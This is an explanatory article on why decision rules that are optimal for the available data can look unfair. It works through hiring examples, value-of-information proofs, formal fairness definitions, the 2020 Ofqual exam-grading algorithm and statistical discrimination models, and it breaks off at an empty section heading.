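# When the best decision rule for the available data looks unfair

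## What does it mean for a rule to be optimal for the data at hand?

A decision rule is a fixed way of turning facts about a person into a decision about that person. Banks use such rules to grant loans, universities to admit students, and hospitals to choose who gets a treatment. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the best rule is the one expected to serve the decision maker's goal most, given what the decision maker can find out. A rule can meet that standard and still strike people as unfair, because the data may leave out what matters most about a person or measure it less accurately for some people than for others. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about what a decision maker should do in such cases.

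### A factory with one fact to go on

In *The requirement of total evidence* (2025), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes a woodworking factory hiring for a job that takes a lot of physical strength. In a version with invented numbers, 100 people apply and 50 are strong enough. A strong worker is worth 2 to the factory (say, two thousand euros a month after wages), a weak one costs it 3 in spoiled wood and accidents, and turning someone away brings 0. The factory cannot test strength; it knows only whether an applicant has done similar work before. Of the 40 who have, 32 (80 percent) are strong enough. Of the 60 who haven't, 18 (30 percent) are.

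The *decision* is whether to hire. The *utility* is the number attached to each result (2, −3 or 0), which expresses the goal. The *usable inputs* are the facts about a person that the decision maker has when deciding, here only experience. A policy is any rule for turning inputs into decisions, including rules that use coin tosses, and a *realisable policy* is one that depends only on the usable inputs. For this factory, "hire the experienced" is realisable, but "hire the strong" is not, because strength is not a usable input.

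Hiring an experienced applicant has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, and hiring a newcomer has an expected utility of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5. The factory therefore does best to hire experienced applicants and reject newcomers. This is its *optimal policy*, meaning that no other realisable policy has a higher expected utility. The *oracle policy* is the rule the factory would follow if it knew the relevant fact about each person.

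| Policy | Hired | Strong but rejected | Weak but hired | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire everybody | 100 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Hire the experienced (optimal) | 40 | 18 | 8 | 40 |
| Hire the strong (oracle) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This vocabulary largely follows *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026). The paper's oracle hires exactly those people who would get a positive score at work, which no employer can know at the interview. The oracle is therefore a benchmark, and the distance to it (60 in the factory's case) is the loss from not knowing those scores in advance.

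### Why the best rule is a threshold

Write $V$ for what a person would be worth if hired, $O$ for the usable inputs, and $\pi(O)$ for the probability with which a policy hires someone with those inputs. The expected utility of the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(U)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(O)\cdot\mathbb{E}(V\mid O)\big].$$

Each kind of applicant adds its own term to this average, so the decision maker can choose for each kind separately. The average is largest when the policy accepts everyone for whom $\mathbb{E}(V\mid O)$ is above zero and rejects everyone for whom it is below. At exactly zero the choice makes no difference. Choosing at random between accepting and rejecting never beats the better of the two options.

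For a yes-or-no fact such as strength, the same rule becomes a cut-off on a probability. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the general form. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the fact holds for a person with inputs $x$. If the fact holds, acting turns out better than holding back by some amount $G$, which counts both the benefit gained and the cost avoided. If it does not hold, acting turns out worse by an amount $L$. Acting is the better bet, or an equally good one, as long as $r(x)\,G$ is no smaller than $(1-r(x))\,L$, which gives the cut-off

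$$r(x)\;\ge\;\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the factory, $G=2$ and $L=3$, so the cut-off is 3/5. Experienced applicants are above it at 80 percent, and newcomers are below it at 30 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detention, the judge should detain anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of committing one.

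The cut-off depends on the goal. If a weak worker might cause a serious accident and so cost 10, the cut-off rises to 83 percent and the factory hires nobody. If a weak worker costs only 0.5, it falls to 20 percent and the factory hires everybody. The available data matter too. If the factory buys a lifting machine and tests everyone, the optimal policy becomes the oracle policy. The applicants are the same in all three cases. A rule is therefore optimal only for a particular goal and set of inputs, and both need to be stated.

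Corbett-Davies and Goel list further conditions for using a single cut-off for everyone. Mistakes must be equally bad whoever they concern, and the decision maker must care only about averages, not about risk. There must be room for everyone who meets the cut-off; a factory with 20 vacancies has to choose among its 40 experienced applicants. And the value of hiring one person must not depend on who else is hired. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the assumptions made in this literature, likewise calls the assumptions about utility strong. When they fail, as they often do in practice, the simple cut-off no longer applies, but the idea of a best realisable policy still does.

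### What one more fact is worth

The *value of information* of an input is the gain in expected utility from being able to use it. Write $W(M)$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach if it uses only the inputs $M$. For a decision maker who already has $M$, the value of adding an input $S$ is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(S\mid M)=W(M\cup\{S\})-W(M).$$

With no inputs, the factory can do no better than hire nobody, which gives a utility of 0. Knowing the applicants' experience raises the best achievable utility to 40, so experience is worth 40 for the hundred applicants. Adding a perfect strength test would raise it by another 60.

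An input can be informative without improving any decision. Suppose reference letters split the experienced applicants into 20 who each have a 90 percent chance of being strong and 20 who each have a 70 percent chance. Both groups stay above the 60 percent cut-off, so the factory hires the same people as before and gains nothing from the letters. An input can also be useless because the decision maker already has the information it contains. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how much a person should eat. An estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count is informative about the person's activity, but it adds nothing to what the program already has.

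The value cannot be negative for an ideal decision maker, because someone who has both $M$ and $S$ can ignore the new input and follow any policy that uses only $M$. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic proof in 1967, and Schurz reconstructs it in two steps, which the factory's numbers can illustrate.

1. Looking at the evidence does not change the expected utility of a fixed action. "Hire everybody" yields −50 overall, and it still does when one adds up the experienced (40 × 1.0) and the newcomers (60 × −1.5).
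2. Looking does allow a different action for each result. The factory can keep the 40 from the first group and take 0 from the second, where its best fixed action brought 0 in all.

The mathematical core is that an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states it as

$$\sum_k\max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k),$$

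where $j$ runs over the possible acts, $k$ over the possible results of looking, and $f(j,k)$ is the expected utility of act $j$ under result $k$, weighted by the probability of that result. The gain is strict unless one act is best whatever the result. Good was not the first to get there. Torsell finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* of 1954.

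Schurz stresses that the proof holds for every utility function. He illustrates it with a hiker who consults a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the proof would still hold if a dictator punished people for carrying umbrellas in the rain. The same is true for an employer who also wants a mixed workforce, because that wish only changes the utilities.

The result holds only if the new fact costs almost nothing to obtain, the decision maker revises probabilities correctly after learning it, and the choice is not itself evidence about the circumstances that determine its payoff. Real managers may not revise probabilities correctly. The last condition excludes Newcomb's paradox, in which a near-perfect forecaster has already arranged the payoffs to match the choice it foresees, but hiring decisions rarely have that structure.

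The theorem's guarantee covers only the decision maker, not the applicants, and this limit matters more for questions of fairness. Suppose hiring a weak worker lowers the factory's utility by 1 instead of 3. Without any inputs, the factory would now hire all hundred people and expect a utility of 50. Once it learns who has experience, it turns the newcomers away because each has an expected utility of −0.1. Its expected utility rises to 56, but 18 strong newcomers lose jobs they would otherwise have had.

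### Too few facts, too few cases

So far we have assumed that the factory knows its percentages exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from people it hired earlier, so "not enough data" can mean two different things.

Data can be limited because it contains too few facts about each person or too few past cases to learn from. In the first case, a factory with records on a million past workers would still find that 30 percent of newcomers are strong, but couldn't tell the 18 strong ones from the other 42. In the second case, the factory's rule can be a poor estimate of the optimal policy. Suppose the factory has only ever hired three newcomers. About one time in five, two or more of them would be strong by luck. The factory would then conclude that newcomers clear the 60 percent cut-off, hire all of them, and lose an average of 1.5 on each.

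Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They split the average error that a learned rule makes on a group $a$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_a=\text{noise}_a+\text{bias}_a+\text{variance}_a.$$

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the given inputs. Variance is the error that comes from which past cases the rule happened to learn from. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that arises when the type of model is too rigid to fit the pattern. More past cases reduce variance, and Chen and colleagues model the error as a curve $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, which falls towards a floor $\delta$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. That floor includes noise, which only new kinds of facts about people can reduce.

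*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) makes the same distinction and uses the traditional name for noise, "irreducible error". The name can mislead, because the error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. As Chen and colleagues point out, one can think of noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, some of which could be measured. The effects of the two shortages also add up. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) studied rules that must keep the gap in acceptance rates between two groups below a set limit. They found that such a limit can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data, and that a finite sample reduces it further because the decision maker has to estimate a separate cut-off for each group.

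Having too few cases is a serious practical problem. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the number of possible combinations of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so almost any sample will lack some combinations. They set this problem aside to concentrate on those that would remain even if we had the optimal rule. The puzzle about optimal rules that look unfair is one of these remaining problems, and it is mainly about missing facts rather than too few cases.

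### What the puzzle is not about

A manager who rejects an experienced woman out of dislike for women gives up an expected utility of 1.0, so the manager's policy is not optimal. Economists call this taste-based discrimination and contrast it with *statistical discrimination*, in which the decision maker treats people differently by group because group membership helps to predict something relevant, as when car insurers charge men more. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the economist Gary Becker also classed an employer who is merely ignorant of some workers' true efficiency as taste-based. It helps here to separate ignorance from hostility, because evidence can correct ignorance. Schurz sets both aside by assuming that the employer's statistical beliefs are well supported, and he still finds a conflict with fairness.

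The goal may also be badly chosen. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. If the police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence, a rule that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate the risk that black defendants pose. More facts about each defendant would not help. A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to consider what the oracle policy would do. If the oracle policy seems fair and the optimal policy does not, missing facts are probably the cause, but if even the oracle policy seems unfair, the goal should be reconsidered.

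### Ways of saying "fair"

Jørgensen and colleagues call a policy *intuitively fair* if people judge it morally appropriate after reflecting on the case as described, before applying any formal definition. They treat these judgments as the final test of a definition, so it counts against a definition if it picks a policy that seems less fair than another. The standard is imprecise, and two thoughtful readers may disagree about the same example. But it applies to policies, so the judgment can depend on which inputs were usable, which makes the standard suitable for evaluating rules that have to work with poor data.

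Formal definitions of fairness compare the treatment of groups that differ in a *protected attribute* $S$, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not be the basis for decisions without special justification. Three of these definitions recur in the debate. Below, $D=1$ means the person is accepted, and $A$ is the relevant ability.

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups:

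$$P(D=1\mid S=s)=P(D=1)\quad\text{for every group } s.$$

*Equalized odds* requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike in the relevant ability:

$$P(D=1\mid A=a,\,S=s)=P(D=1\mid A=a)\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } s.$$

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision would have been the same, or equally likely, had the person's protected attribute been different:

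$$P(D_{S:=s}=1\mid O)=P(D=1\mid O)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

where $D_{S:=s}$ is the decision the person would have received with the attribute set to $s$. Some authors use other names for the first two: *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) has "independence" for demographic parity and "separation" for the family that includes equalized odds.

However one defines fairness, the decision maker can only choose among realisable policies. Jørgensen and colleagues believe that the usable inputs are sometimes so poor that none of these policies is intuitively fair. They tentatively suggest that the optimal policy may still be the best option, as long as the goal passes a test they propose, called value-of-information fairness. Others would rather change the rule or refuse to use it.

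## How can missing facts make the best available rule look unfair?

Jørgensen and colleagues describe an employer who knows less about applicants than the woodworking factory, which had some information about their working lives. The job is physically demanding, but for some reason the employer can judge applicants only by the length of their hair. Hair length is a *proxy*, an input that matters only because it is correlated with something unobserved. Men tend to be stronger than women and to have shorter hair, so short hair is weak evidence of strength.

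### Hiring by hair length

Half the applicants are men ($S=1$) and half are women ($S=-1$). Strength $P$ and hair $H$ both depend on sex and on individual variation:

$$P=S+\varepsilon_P,\qquad H=S+\varepsilon_H,$$

where the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the size of the two effects of sex open, and setting both to 1 makes the results easy to compute. Hiring someone brings the employer $P$, which is negative for a person too weak for the work. Rejecting someone brings 0. A "strong" applicant is one with $P$ above zero. Short hair counts here as a high $H$; in the paper's formulas the stronger group has the longer hair, which makes no difference to the results.

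The expected strength of a person with hair score $H$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(P\mid H)=\frac{e^{H}-e^{-H}}{e^{H}+e^{-H}},$$

which is positive exactly when $H$ is positive. The optimal policy is therefore to hire everyone whose hair is shorter than average. With other inputs, the employer would do best to follow other rules.

| Usable input | Optimal policy | Expected utility per applicant | Men hired | Women hired | Strong women hired |
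|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hire nobody (or everybody) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hair length | Hire those with $H>0$ | 0.34 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Sex | Hire the men | 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Strength | Hire those with $P>0$ | 0.58 | 84% | 16% | 100% |

Hiring by hair length and hiring by strength both lead to hiring 84 percent of men and 16 percent of women, so they violate demographic parity to the same degree. Yet most people would accept a strength test for heavy labour, and hardly anyone would accept a hair test. The gap in hiring rates cannot explain why people react differently, because it is the same under both rules.

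The hair rule makes about the same number of mistakes for each sex, so counting mistakes does not explain why it looks unfair either. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, there are about 841 strong men and 159 strong women. For each sex, the rule wrongly rejects about 134 strong people and wrongly accepts about 134 weak people. Those rejections make up 16 percent of the strong men but 84 percent of the strong women. A strong woman therefore has a 16 percent chance of getting the job, while a weak man has an 84 percent chance. With a strength test, her chance would be 100 percent and his would be zero. Equalized odds distinguishes the hair rule from the strength test because it compares people who are alike in the relevant ability.

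The arithmetic also reveals where the employer's gain comes from. Among people of the same sex, hair length carries no information about strength. The men hired by their hair are on average exactly as strong as men in general, with a mean of 1, and the same goes for women, with a mean of −1. So for any rule that uses only hair, sex or both,

$$\mathbb{E}(U)=\tfrac12\,(\text{hiring rate of men}-\text{hiring rate of women}).$$

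For the hair rule, this is half of 68 percentage points, or 0.34. The employer gains only by favouring men over women, so a hair rule that hired both at the same rate would be worth nothing. The strength test produces the same gap, also worth 0.34, but it earns a further 0.24 by picking the strong people within each sex. The gap is a by-product of selecting for strength under the test but the only source of profit under the hair rule, which is a plausible reason why the hair rule seems unfair even though the group rates match.

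### Which person the best rule favours

Four invented applicants show what this means for individuals.

| Applicant | Strength $P$ | Hair score $H$ | Employer knows hair | Employer knows sex | Employer knows strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −0.5 | 1.2 | hired | hired | rejected |
| Ben | 0.8 | −0.3 | rejected | hired | hired |
| Clara | 1.0 | −0.8 | rejected | rejected | hired |
| Dora | −1.2 | 0.4 | hired | rejected | rejected |

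Each column shows who gets the job under an optimal policy, and no two columns favour the same pair. Clara, the strongest of the four, gets the job only if the employer can test strength, and Dora, the weakest, gets it only if the employer can look at nothing but hair. As in the factory example, a rule is optimal only for a given set of inputs, and here changing the inputs changes who gets the job.

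An additional fact never lowers the employer's expected utility, but it can take away good applicants' chance of being hired, as it did for the strong newcomers at the factory. Suppose the employer who knows everyone's hair length also learns their sex. Expected utility rises from 0.34 to 0.50, and hair length becomes useless, since it mattered only as a clue to sex. The best rule now turns away all women, so a strong woman's chance falls from 16 percent to zero, and most people would consider the rule less fair than before. Hair length and sex both become irrelevant only if the employer measures strength. An extra fact can also reverse which group faces the higher bar, as adding a résumé score does in a simulated university admission by Jørgensen and colleagues.

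Jørgensen and colleagues count this among the cases in which no realisable policy is fair. They point out that an applicant could change the outcome by getting a haircut before the interview. Still, they doubt that the hair rule is worse than treating everyone alike, which here means hiring everybody, nobody or a random selection, all of which are worth 0.

They also consider what follows if one rejects the hair rule. Their framework requires choosing *essential features*, facts that would be a legitimate basis for the decision even if they were correlated with sex. If strength is essential, the employer may use hair to guess it. If it isn't, the employer should change the goal, for example by measuring each person's strength against the average for their sex ($P-S$ instead of $P$). Hair length doesn't predict that difference, so the recommended rule then treats everyone alike. The paper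 therefore suggests that people who reject the hair rule may, deep down, doubt that strength is essential. That may be true of some, but a person can fully accept a strength test and still object to judging Clara by her hair, so the objection need not be about the goal.

### When the outcomes are fair and the predictions are not

The employer's problem begins with a real difference in average strength. Missing facts can also produce a gap between groups when the outcomes contain almost none. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, examine when this happens. "Labels" are the recorded outcomes that a program learns to predict, such as whether past applicants passed a test. The paper compares the gap between two groups in the predictions $\hat Y$ with the gap in the labels $Y$:

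$$\big|\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid a_1)-\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid a_0)\big|-\big|\mathbb{E}(Y\mid a_1)-\mathbb{E}(Y\mid a_0)\big|,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the groups. If the result is positive, the program has widened the gap, and the paper speaks of introduced unfairness.

In the simplest example, 80 percent of male applicants have a degree in mathematics and the rest in statistics, while for women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent, so men pass 1.2 percentage points more often than women. A program that must predict "pass" or "fail" from the degree alone makes the fewest mistakes if it predicts a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It then predicts a pass for 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The 1.2-point gap in actual results becomes a 60-point gap in predictions, even though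 no other rule based only on the degree would be more accurate.

The problem disappears if the program may state a probability instead. It gives mathematicians 0.51 and statisticians 0.49, and the gap is 1.2 points again. So the problem depends on how mistakes are scored as well as on the data. Ashurst and colleagues prove two results about this for optimal predictors, both stated in terms of a diagram of which variables influence which.

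The broader theorem covers any way of scoring mistakes. A diagram allows introduced unfairness if and only if the program has an input that is both potentially useful for the prediction and statistically connected to group membership. Here "allows" means that for some choice of probabilities, though not necessarily all, every optimal predictor widens the gap. The condition is easy to meet, since most useful facts about people have some correlation with sex or race.

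The narrower theorem concerns scoring methods that reward a program for stating the expected outcome, such as squared error. Introduced unfairness then requires two more things: the program does not have group membership as an input, and group membership would still help it to predict. The proof is short. If group membership is among the inputs, or would add nothing to them, then the average prediction for group $a$ is

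$$\mathbb{E}(\hat Y\mid a)=\mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y\mid \text{inputs})\mid a\big)=\mathbb{E}(Y\mid a),$$

and the predictions have the same gap as the labels.

A second example meets the extra conditions. Equal numbers of men and women take a course, and half of each group has high musical aptitude. A fair final test is passed by 95 percent of the talented students and 5 percent of the others, so men and women do equally well. The program has to predict that result from an initial test that disadvantages women. Every talented man passes the initial test, but only 90 percent of talented women do, along with 5 percent of untalented students of either sex. The best estimate of the chance of final success is 0.905 for students who passed the initial test and about 0.1 for those who failed. On average, men receive estimates 4 percentage points higher than women's, even though their final results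 are the same. The program cannot tell men from women, so it gives everyone who failed the initial test the same estimate, although some of those women are talented and none of the men are.

Once the program knows each student's sex, the average gap vanishes. A woman who failed the initial test now gets 0.14. But a woman who passed gets 0.903 instead of 0.905, because the test is less accurate for women. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that talented women who passed may resent this. The theorem equalises only group averages, so some individuals can still get a lower score.

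Another limit is that the theorem fits decisions about amounts, such as how much an insurer should pay out, better than yes-or-no decisions such as hiring and admissions. A decision maker who uses a cut-off to turn probabilities into yes or no is again making all-or-nothing predictions, as in the example of the two degrees. Accepting each person at random with the stated probability would preserve the result, but the optimal policy for a simple yes-or-no choice does not need randomness.

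Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met the conditions of each theorem. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20 percent of the models with all-or-nothing scoring and in 16 percent of those where the program reported expected values. The effect therefore doesn't depend on an unusual choice of numbers, but because the models were random, these percentages don't measure how often the gap widens in real institutions.

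The overall gap between groups can also fail to show the effect of a missing fact. Suppose reviewers score job applications partly on coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. A program trained to imitate their scores is given only each applicant's degree, so it uses the degree as a stand-in for coding experience. It will rate statistics below mathematics, though both are equally valuable for the job, because more statisticians are women and fewer statisticians have coded. Ashurst and colleagues give numbers for a version in which the reviewers are simply biased, adding a point for men and subtracting one for women. Each degree deserves a score of 5, but the program gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, yet every statistician, male or female, loses 0.6 points because the subject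 is popular with women.

The hair rule passes the overall measure too. Among men, 84 percent are strong, and among women, 16 percent are. The rule hires men and women at exactly those rates, so it adds nothing to the existing gap. Hiring by sex would widen the gap by 32 points. A comparison of groups would therefore find a problem only with the sex rule, even though the hair rule rejects 84 percent of strong women.

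### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which students take at about 18 and universities use to select applicants. Almost 275,000 students had entered for some 718,000 A-level exams. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) sets out how Ofqual, the exams regulator, produced grades without exams.

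For each subject, teachers supplied the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students within each grade. Ofqual trusted the rankings more. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third too high and a sixth too low, but that the correlation between predicted and actual grades was fairly strong, at 0.76 to 0.85. The 2020 predictions fitted this pattern. If Ofqual had adopted them unchanged, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. The education minister had also told the regulator to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible.

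Ofqual considered lowering all teachers' grades by the same amount. That would have kept the national totals stable, but students with generous teachers would have kept their advantage over students with strict ones. It also considered predicting each student's grade from that student's earlier exam results. But the correlation between earlier results and A-level results is only 0.57 to 0.71, and Ofqual thought that overruling teachers' rankings on that basis might be "akin to profiling". It chose a middle course, predicting how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject and assigning them in the order of the teachers' ranking.

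Ofqual and the exam boards compared eleven ways to make that prediction on the 2019 exams. They used only data from before 2019 and counted how often the predicted grade matched the real one. Three methods carried a school's past grades forward, and eight used regression models to predict students' marks or grades. The first three were consistently among the most accurate, across large and small schools and across schools with high and low results. They were also easier to run for up to 157 qualifications at once. Ofqual chose the simplest of the three after an analysis of eight subjects suggested that its errors depended less on a school's social make-up than the errors of a variant that gave less weight to small samples.

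The method works as follows. Let $c$ be the share of a school's students who achieved a certain grade or better in the subject over the past three years. Let $p$ be the share one would have expected from those students' earlier exam results, given the national pattern, and $q$ the share one would expect from this year's students. If earlier results are available for a proportion $r$ of the students, the prediction is

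$$c+r\,(q-p).$$

Ofqual's report gives the example of a school where 89 students took a subject over three years. Of these, 6.7 percent got an A*, 19.1 percent got an A or better, and 4.5 percent failed. Suppose 30 students were due to take the exam in 2020, and their earlier results were like those of their predecessors. Leaving aside small national adjustments, about two would get an A*, three or four would get an A, and the last one or two in the ranking would fail. They would fail because a similar share of their predecessors did, even if their teachers thought they would pass. Similarly, at a school where nobody has had an A* in three years, an exceptional student will not get one unless the year group as a whole has better earlier results than its predecessors.

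#### Different rules for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when a class has only a few students. Ofqual therefore combined the size of this year's class, $n_{\text{now}}$, and the number of past students, $n_{\text{past}}$, into one figure:

$$\bar n=\left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}}+\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $\bar n$ was below 5, or the school had no past students in the subject, students received their teachers' grades. If $\bar n$ was above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. Between 5 and 15, the weight shifted gradually from the teachers' grades to the prediction. A class of 6 at a school with 30 past students in the subject has an $\bar n$ of 10, so the teachers' grades and the prediction each count for half.

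Because teachers tended to be generous, students in small classes came out ahead. The effect by subject was large.

| Subject | Schools where only the teachers' grades counted | Share of A or better, compared with the statistical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | +19.7 points |
| German | 70% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 69% | +17.5 points |
| Mathematics | 9% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | +0.5 points |
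| Biology | 8% | +0.6 points |

Ofqual had foreseen this. It could have offset the generous grading in each subject by marking down students in larger classes, but it decided not to because that would have penalised them for other people's lenient grades. Students in larger classes still had to compete for university places with students whose grades had not gone through the same process.

#### The regulator's defence

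Nearly 59 percent of A-level grades matched the teachers' proposals. The calculation lowered 39.1 percent, or about 281,000 grades, and raised 2.2 percent. Most changes were by one grade, but 3.5 percent of entries, about 25,000, dropped by two grades or more.

Ofqual defended the procedure mainly as a way to treat students at different schools fairly. Teachers had no chance to agree on a common standard, so without a correction, students' grades would have depended on how optimistic their teachers were. Inflated grades would also have been unfair to students in the years before and after, who compete for the same places and jobs. Where Ofqual had discretion, it often chose the more lenient option, for instance by assuming that every student would have taken every exam. The share of grades at A or better was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

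Ofqual reported that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 percent of students in the 2019 test received a grade within one step of their real one, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. It judged this broadly similar to the reliability of grades in normal years, when two competent examiners may also give the same script different grades. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. The largest effect in its subject tests was in history at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. Where the share of white students from poor families was 10 percentage points higher, the method overpredicted the proportion of passes at grade 4 or better by 1.6 points.

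#### The objections

Statisticians had misgivings well before the results came out. In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual required. In August, the society asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's watchdog for official statistics, to review the method. One of the society's concerns was that outside experts could not examine the model's details until students had their grades.

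The published figures also leave some doubt about the method's accuracy. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for the 2019 test, so it used the order of the students' actual exam marks. The test therefore assumed perfect rankings, and the real ones, though good, were not perfect. "Within one grade" is also a generous standard, because A levels have only seven possible results, including a fail, and a single grade can decide whether a student gets into university.

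A more basic objection is that the calculation left out useful information. In larger classes it used only the order in which teachers ranked their students, not the grades they proposed. Those grades were too high on average, but they contained information about individual students that a school's past results could not supply, such as whether this year's best student was much better than last year's. An ideal decision maker would correct the grades for generosity and still give them some weight. Ofqual examined a formula of this kind, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of $6/(\bar n+6)$, or 17 percent for an $\bar n$ of 30. It rejected the formula because it wanted larger schools to depend on the statistics alone, and it argued that nobody could test how reliable the 2020 teachers' grades were, since no earlier year had comparable ones. That is a serious reason for caution, though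 it applies equally to the small classes where teachers' grades decided everything. The chosen method was the most suitable of the eleven that Ofqual compared, but this does not show that it was the best policy for all the data Ofqual held.

Even with a better formula, nobody would have known how each student would have performed in the exam. The school's past results stood in for part of that missing fact, much as hair length did for strength. The parallel isn't exact, because past results are far better evidence than hair length and the rankings did distinguish between students at the same school. But a talented student at a school with weak results was in a position like Clara's. Ofqual checked for bias by comparing groups and schools, and such comparisons can find little bias even when many students receive the wrong grade.

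#### What the teachers' grades changed

Students received their calculated A-level grades on 13 August 2020. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual replaced them with the grades teachers had proposed, except where the calculated grade was higher.

In Ofqual's figures, 27.6 percent of calculated grades were an A or better, compared with 37.7 percent of teachers' grades. Since students kept the higher of the two, the final share was at least 37.7 percent, a rise of ten points. This change helped everyone whose grade the calculation had lowered, including students with good reason to think that their school's past results had pulled their grades down. It also brought back the differences between schools that the calculation had been designed to remove. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.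 Students whose teachers had been more cautious gained little or nothing, and now had to compete with others of the same age across the country whose grades had gone up.

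## Why does less reliable information about a group count against its members?

When Ofqual combined a school's past results with its teachers' grades, it gave the past results more weight the more students they covered. An employer can similarly combine an applicant's test score with the average ability of the applicant's group. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), the economist Edmund Phelps worked out how an employer with no dislike of any group would do this. He compares this employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule makes sense if the hotel's food is probably worse and checking restaurants takes too much effort.

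### Mixing a score with a group average

Write $A$ for a person's ability and $G$ for the score on a test. The score equals ability plus random noise:

$$G=A+\varepsilon.$$

Within the group, ability follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to ability and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The employer sees $G$ and the person's group, but not $A$.

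A sensible estimate starts at the group's mean and moves some fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the score, which gives $\mu+\gamma(G-\mu)$. This estimate misses the person's true ability by $(1-\gamma)(A-\mu)-\gamma\varepsilon$, and the average square of that error is

$$(1-\gamma)^2\sigma_A^2+\gamma^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives the best fraction, and with it the estimate:

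$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}(A\mid G)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu+\gamma\,G.$$

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, call $\gamma$ the reliability of the score. If the test is perfect, $\gamma$ is 1 and the employer ignores the group's mean, but as the test approaches pure noise, $\gamma$ falls toward 0 and the employer treats everyone as about average for their group.

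Suppose two groups both have a mean ability of 50 and a variance of 100, but the test has a noise variance of 25 for one group and 100 for the other, giving reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. A score of 70 leads to an estimate of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. A score of 30 leads to estimates of 34 and 40. Low scorers therefore gain from an unreliable test, because the employer attributes more of their low score to chance.

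Phelps focused mainly on other differences between groups, such as a lower average or a wider spread of ability, and gave unequal reliability one paragraph near the end. Aigner and Cain thought unequal reliability was more realistic. Researchers had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American universities use for admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues cite a similar finding for poorer students in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025). Interviews may also be less reliable for minority applicants if they and employers find it harder to communicate, a possibility Fang and Moro mention in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010).

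When scores are less reliable, employers' estimates of people also depend more on their group's reputation. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), which models the expansion of colleges in India, uses the same formula to make this point about graduates' wages. In the example above, if employers lower their estimate of both groups' averages by 10 points, their estimate of each member falls by 2 points in the first group and 5 in the second, whatever the person scored.

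### Two bars for equally able applicants

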